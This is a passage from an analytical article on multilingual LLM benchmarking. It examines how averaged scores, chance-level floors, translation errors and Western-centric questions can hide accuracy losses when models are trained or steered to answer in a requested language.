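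One possible reason is that the model misunderstood the question before it began to reason. Kang and colleagues, cited by Mofakhami and colleagues, attribute the gap between languages to such misunderstandings. They found that translating only the questions a model was likely to misread gave most of the benefit of translating everything. Tam and colleagues' MATH-500 results suggest that understanding and reasoning both matter. With English reasoning, their four models averaged 87.7% on Chinese questions and 57.4% on Swahili ones. That 30-point gap can't come from reasoning in Swahili, though errors in the machine-translated questions may explain some of it. Switching the reasoning to Swahili lowered accuracy by another 31.5 points.

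Results for well-resourced languages are the best evidence that reasoning in a language other than English does not inherently reduce accuracy by much. The 14B distilled R1 model scored 89.8% on Chinese MATH-500 questions when it reasoned in Chinese and 88.4% when it reasoned in English. QwQ 32B scored 93.2% on Spanish questions when it reasoned in Spanish and 92.2% when it reasoned in English. These differences are small enough to be chance, but if leaving English inherently caused a substantial loss, both models should have scored lower without it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied a script filter to logic puzzles, with almost no loss of accuracy in Chinese and a very large loss in Hindi.

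The training experiments also support the data explanation. Mofakhami and colleagues trained on about two million English reasoning examples and no more than 5,000 in most other languages, yet the loss in accuracy was only a few points outside hard maths. In a separate experiment, they replaced a tenth of the training mixture with ordinary multilingual questions and answers without reasoning. In languages where the model had seen no reasoning traces, the share of MGSM traces in the question's language rose from 46% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. If reasoning outside English were always worse, accuracy should have fallen as the model did more of it. But the extra data may have taught the model those languages better, and without it the model might have scored higher still by reasoning in English.

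Some loss of accuracy remains in every study that trained models this way, and either explanation could account for it. Even the models that Dobler and colleagues trained on all 11 languages had already been trained on far more English than Telugu. Either explanation could also account for the wider losses when Choo and colleagues' TLPO method treated English words as errors. A decisive test would train a model on equal amounts of text and reasoning in English and another language, then compare its accuracy when it reasons in each.

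Models do better on some questions when they use a language other than English. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B failed 3–9% of MGSM problems when it reasoned in English but solved them when it reasoned in another language, with the share depending on the language. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. On questions about local customs, Tam and colleagues found that using the local language raised average scores by 1.0 point for Southern Europe and 2.9 points for Oceania.

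## How can averages and per-language scores hide a loss?

An average over several languages can hide a severe loss in one of them. In experiments by Choo and colleagues, preference training with DPO lowered MMMLU accuracy by 2.3 points on average but lowered Qwen3 8B's Japanese score by 22 points. A single language's score can also hide a loss, because a model that already scored near chance has little accuracy left to lose.

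### One failure in sixteen

Choo and colleagues compute each average over 16 trained models. The table shows how many points of MMMLU accuracy each model gained or lost after DPO and after TLPO, which retrains the model only where an answer switches to the wrong language.

| Model | Method | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −1.64 | −3.57 | −2.37 | −0.49 |
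| Llama 3.1 8B | TLPO | +0.41 | −4.57 | −1.64 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | DPO | −0.72 | −0.05 | −0.34 | −22.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | TLPO | −1.31 | −0.42 | −0.45 | +0.36 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −0.38 | −2.21 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Ministral 8B | TLPO | −2.14 | −3.30 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | DPO | +0.53 | −0.36 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TLPO | +0.27 | −0.49 | −0.01 | +0.16 |

After DPO, Qwen's Japanese accuracy fell from 67.68% to 45.66%, while its scores in the other three languages fell by less than a point. Without the Japanese case, the average loss across the other 15 trained models is 1.0 points for DPO and 0.9 for TLPO. On the mean of all ten accuracy tests, the same models lose 0.35 points with DPO and 0.31 with TLPO. TLPO's accuracy advantage over DPO therefore comes almost entirely from one trained model, although TLPO also controlled the language slightly better. DPO seems to reduce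 accuracy about as much as TLPO most of the time, with some risk of a much larger loss, but one such failure in 16 models is too few to estimate that risk.

A developer who checked only the language would have missed this failure, because Qwen's response pass rate in Japanese rose from 98.3% to 99.2%. The score on the science test ARC-Challenge also barely changed, going from 90.4% to 90.6%. But accuracy on the maths test MATH fell from 74.7% to 7.9%, and the score for following instructions in Japanese fell from 62.1% to 2.2%. The model's answers probably often stopped early or took a form that the scorer couldn't read, since a model that had lost most of its mathematical ability would be unlikely to still answer 91% of ARC-Challenge correctly.

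ORPO, which learned from the same kind of answer pairs, also did worse for Japanese, losing 17 points on MMMLU, so the Japanese pairs may be the cause. But SFT doesn't use pairs, and Qwen's MATH score also fell sharply for two languages after SFT. The versions trained for Arabic and Korean scored 73.4% and 72.6%, while those trained for Chinese and Japanese scored 10.1% and 11.0%. The published average, 41.8%, is more than 30 points from each of these scores.

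TLPO has a milder version of the same problem, because its average loss of 0.8 points hides a larger loss in Arabic. Llama's Arabic accuracy fell from 47.19% to 42.62%, a drop of about 640 of the 14,042 questions and far more than chance would explain. Ministral and Gemma also lost the most in Arabic. Across the four models, accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points in Arabic and 0.4 in the other three languages. The number of responses that needed correcting doesn't seem to explain the difference. Before training, 5.1% of Llama's Korean responses to MMMLU contained a foreign word, compared with 3.3% of its Arabic ones, yet its Korean accuracy fell much less.

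### Adding English tests to the average

Choo and colleagues summarise accuracy as the mean of ten tests, but seven of the ten are entirely in English. For Llama trained with TLPO in Arabic, the loss is concentrated in the other three:

| Test | Before | After | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU in Arabic | 47.19% | 42.62% | −4.57 |
| Following instructions in Arabic | 46.03% | 38.08% | −7.95 |
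| English maths problems, answered in Arabic | 74.86% | 65.18% | −9.68 |
| **Mean of these three** | 56.03% | 48.63% | −7.40 |
| **Mean of the seven English tests** | 56.13% | 55.64% | −0.50 |
| **Mean of all ten** | 56.10% | 53.53% | −2.57 |

The ten-test mean is a weighted sum of the two groups:

0.3 × (−7.40) + 0.7 × (−0.50) = −2.57

Averaging this result with those of the other 15 trained models reduces the loss again, to the 0.27 points shown in the headline comparison. Someone who uses Llama in Arabic would still face a loss of about seven points.

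The English tests are still worth running, because they can reveal damage outside the target language, as they did for Qwen. But their scores need a separate average. Otherwise, a study could make almost any intervention look harmless by adding tests that the intervention hardly affects.

### A higher average and a lower score in Swahili

An average can also rise while one language gets worse. Sterz and colleagues tested their steering method, ReCoVeR, on MultiQ questions in seven languages, instructing the model to answer in a language other than the question's. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's results by answer language, with the pass rate measured by line.

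| Answer language | Pass rate | Joint accuracy | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9% → 98.7% | 0.9% → 34.9% | +34.0 |
| Chinese | 25.1% → 96.6% | 16.9% → 34.9% | +18.0 |
| German | 36.7% → 96.8% | 22.1% → 34.9% | +12.8 |
| Farsi | 34.9% → 98.9% | 13.7% → 22.7% | +9.0 |
| French | 32.7% → 97.2% | 23.7% → 27.9% | +4.2 |
| Turkish | 36.7% → 96.5% | 17.1% → 21.3% | +4.2 |
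| Basque | 48.1% → 92.1% | 16.2% → 13.7% | −2.5 |
| Swahili | 38.6% → 72.4% | 22.2% → 13.1% | −9.1 |
| **Average** | 33.1% → 93.7% | 16.6% → 25.4% | +8.8 |

English accounts for nearly half of the average gain. Without steering, Llama almost never answered in English when the prompt was in another language, so its joint accuracy for English started at 0.9%, which left room for a large gain. The average gain over the other seven languages is 5.2 points.

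In Swahili, the pass rate nearly doubled, but the share of usable answers fell by two-fifths, or 9.1 points. Steering moved a lot of output into Swahili, so it probably also reduced the share of answers that were correct but in another language. If it did, task accuracy fell by more than 9.1 points. The percentages suggest that the number of usable answers fell from 44 to 26 out of 198. That fall is statistically significant even if the two sets of correct answers don't overlap, but the evidence is weaker after accounting for the choice of Swahili as the worst of eight languages.

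The same model lost nothing on Swahili MMLU when it only had to pick a letter, though the steering may have been gentler in that test. Joint accuracy in Swahili rose for both Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Qwen's largest loss was 4.7 points in Farsi, and Gemma's only loss was half a point in English. A developer therefore can't assume that a language is safe just because another model did well in it.

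### When there is little accuracy left to lose

On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

The closer a score is to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the less it can fall when a model gets worse. In Choo and colleagues' results, SFT cut Qwen's average score on GPQA, which also has four options, from 45.8% to 33.8%. Llama's GPQA average was already close to guessing and went from 26.4% to 27.9%, even though the same training cut its MMMLU accuracy by 13 points.

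Small models have the same problem on translated versions of MMLU. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in several ways, and most of them scored between 25% and 28% on Global MMLU. The paper concluded that the test couldn't distinguish the training methods at that size and based its analysis on other benchmarks.

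A simple correction is to measure how much of the accuracy above guessing disappeared:

chance-corrected loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 25%)

After TLPO, Llama's Arabic score fell by 4.57 points, which is 21% of the 22.19 points it had scored above chance. The same drop would be only 9% of Qwen's above-chance accuracy in Chinese. ORPO lowered Llama's Korean score from 49.15% to 34.64%, a loss of about 30% of its raw score and 60% of its above-chance accuracy. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training data, rescales its scores against chance so that it can combine tests with different numbers of options.

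The correction for guessing assumes that the model always chooses an option. In *TLUE* (2025), a benchmark for Tibetan, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 16.5% on an MMLU-style test and ChatGPT scored 3.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models must often have failed to give a valid answer. If only 60% of replies contain an option, guessing scores about 15%. Researchers should therefore report the share of replies without a valid answer alongside the corrected loss.

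Guessing can also yield more than 25%. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating a question separately from its options can give the answer away through grammatical gender, for instance if only one option agrees with the question's wording. A model could then answer some questions correctly from grammar alone.

### Gains that cancel losses

A language's average can stay the same because a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. After TLPO training in Korean, Ministral's mean over ten tests fell by only 0.02 points, but its accuracy on maths problems answered in Korean fell by 2.7 points and its score for following Korean instructions by 2.0. The largest offsetting gain was 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions. That gain is nine extra correct answers and could easily be chance, but it affects the mean as much as a 4.5-point change on MMMLU, which is about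 630 answers.

In MMLU's overall score, a gain in business could also offset a loss in the humanities. Even without an offsetting gain, a large loss in one subject can barely change the total. An average subject has about 250 of the 14,042 questions, so a 20-point drop in accuracy in one such subject would lower the overall score by only 0.35 points, even if the subject were one that matters to the user, such as clinical knowledge for a hospital.

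Reporting all 57 subjects in every language would produce hundreds of noisy scores. A reasonable compromise is to report scores for four or five broad groups, such as science, medicine, the humanities, the social sciences and business, and for any single subject that matters to the intended users.

### Translation errors and American questions

Translated questions contain errors, even when professionals translate them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked 144 sampled items from MMMLU and found major defects in 38. In 23 cases, the answer options no longer matched the English ones. They also found that the translated questions for high-school world history don't line up with the English rows, so a researcher who matches translations by row number would compare different questions in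 that subject.

If a defect makes a question unanswerable, the model can only guess, with or without the intervention, so the question can't show a loss. If all 38 defects were that serious, about a quarter of the test would be useless, and a true loss of four points would appear as three. The real effect is probably smaller. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied machine translations of MMLU and two other tests into European languages. A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 to 8 points, whereas making a question unanswerable would have lowered it far more for most models.

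Thellmann and colleagues estimate that translation errors lower the overall score by about 4.3 points. Correcting for the errors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, because they affected every model by a similar amount. Translation errors should therefore be less of a problem for tests of language control, which compare a model with a modified version of itself, than for comparisons between languages. If one translation has more errors than another, the resulting difference in scores will look like a gap in the model's ability.

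The scoring method can distort a language's score even more. Yeom and colleagues asked ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions with an option letter and a short explanation. When the researchers compared the letters with the answer key, accuracy was 19.8 points higher in English than in Hindi. When they used another language model as the judge, the gap shrank to 3.8 points, because the judge often accepted wrong answers. Such a lenient judge could make a real five-point loss in Hindi look like a one-point loss.

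Many MMLU questions also require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required such knowledge, including 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Most cultural questions were about the West, and about three-quarters of those were about the United States.

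This matters for language control because a model probably learned about American law mostly from English text. If an intervention makes that knowledge harder to reach, the score will fall, even though a student in Hyderabad may never need it. But the model could lose much of its knowledge about India with hardly any effect on the score, because South Asia accounts for only 4% of the cultural labels.

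Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the culture-dependent questions separately from the rest. In their tests of 14 models, these questions changed the ranking more than the others did, and scores on them varied more between languages. But the two groups also differ in subject. Models did better on the culture-dependent questions in the full set, probably because few of them were about science or medicine, but worse on them in a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds. A loss that appears only in the culture-dependent group could therefore be a loss on humanities questions.

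### Missing languages and bad prose

Even Global MMLU omits Thai, Tamil and Basque, so it could not have shown Llama's loss in Basque under steering. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) found that the languages researchers include in a test often give a misleading picture of how models perform in languages with little training data.

Training a model for one language can also reduce its accuracy in another that nobody tests. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, reports that two families of models built for particular groups of languages did better in those languages but often did worse in others. Choo and colleagues tested each trained model only in its target language and in English, so they would not have detected a loss in Arabic in a version of Qwen trained for Korean.

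Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how well a model writes. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* found that models' errors on multilingual tests of reasoning and general knowledge came from faulty logic and missing facts, not from misunderstanding the language. A model could therefore write much worse Turkish after an intervention and keep its MMLU score. For example, ReCoVeR's French answer about the star closest to Earth correctly named the Sun, but Sterz and colleagues note that it was ungrammatical.

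A model can choose the right letter and still give a faulty explanation. Yeom and colleagues read about 300 of their models' MMMLU responses and counted an answer as correct only if the explanation was correct too. This made accuracy 13.7 points lower than scoring by letter alone, which means that roughly a quarter of the responses with the right letter had a faulty explanation. Language control changes the explanation more than any other part of the answer, so researchers should have fluent speakers read a sample of responses from before and after the intervention.

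### A reporting table

A short table could show most of these problems. The one below gives the proposed entries for three of the cases above, with changes in percentage points. "Worst language" means the language with the largest loss.

| Entry | TLPO, Llama 3.1 8B, MMMLU | DPO, Qwen3 8B, MMMLU | ReCoVeR, Llama 3.1 8B, MultiQ across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | −1.5 | −5.8 | +8.8 (joint accuracy) |
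| Change per language | Chinese +0.4, Japanese −0.3, Korean −1.6, Arabic −4.6 | Arabic −0.05, Korean −0.3, Chinese −0.7, Japanese −22.0 | From +34.0 in English to −9.1 in Swahili |
| Worst language | Arabic | Japanese | Swahili |
| English change | −0.5 on seven other tests | −30.4 on seven other tests | +34.0 as the answer language |
| Chance-corrected loss, worst language | 21% | About 52% | Not applicable |
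| Task accuracy, worst language | 47.2% → 42.6% | 67.7% → 45.7% | Not reported |
| Joint accuracy, worst language | 43.9–47.2% → 42.4–42.6% | 67.3–67.7% → 44.7–45.7% | 22.2% → 13.1% |

The ranges for joint accuracy follow from the published pass rates, because joint accuracy can be below task accuracy by at most the share of responses that failed the language check. For Llama in Arabic, joint accuracy fell by at least 1.3 points. After TLPO, the model therefore gave fewer correct answers in Arabic, although almost all its responses were now free of foreign words.

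Both kinds of accuracy belong in the table because models often ignore the requested language. Yeom and colleagues sampled responses from three benchmarks and found that only 61.4% were in the language they had requested. When they requested English, only 34.0% were in English. A score labelled "Korean" may therefore cover many answers that a Korean reader can't use.

The English entries are the least satisfactory. The best measure would be accuracy on English MMLU before and after the intervention, in the same format as the translations. The seven English tests for TLPO and DPO cover different subjects, and the ReCoVeR figure mostly reflects better language control. When the prompt and answer were both in English, ReCoVeR lowered Llama's joint accuracy by 6.5 points.

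The score change for the worst language should also have a confidence interval, because the lowest of many noisy results tends to show a loss even if the intervention is harmless. Suppose the intervention switches 6% of answers between right and wrong in each of MMMLU's 14 languages, with gains and losses equally likely. If the changes are independent, the worst language will show an average loss of about 0.35 points by chance. Llama's 4.6-point loss in Arabic is about 13 times as large.
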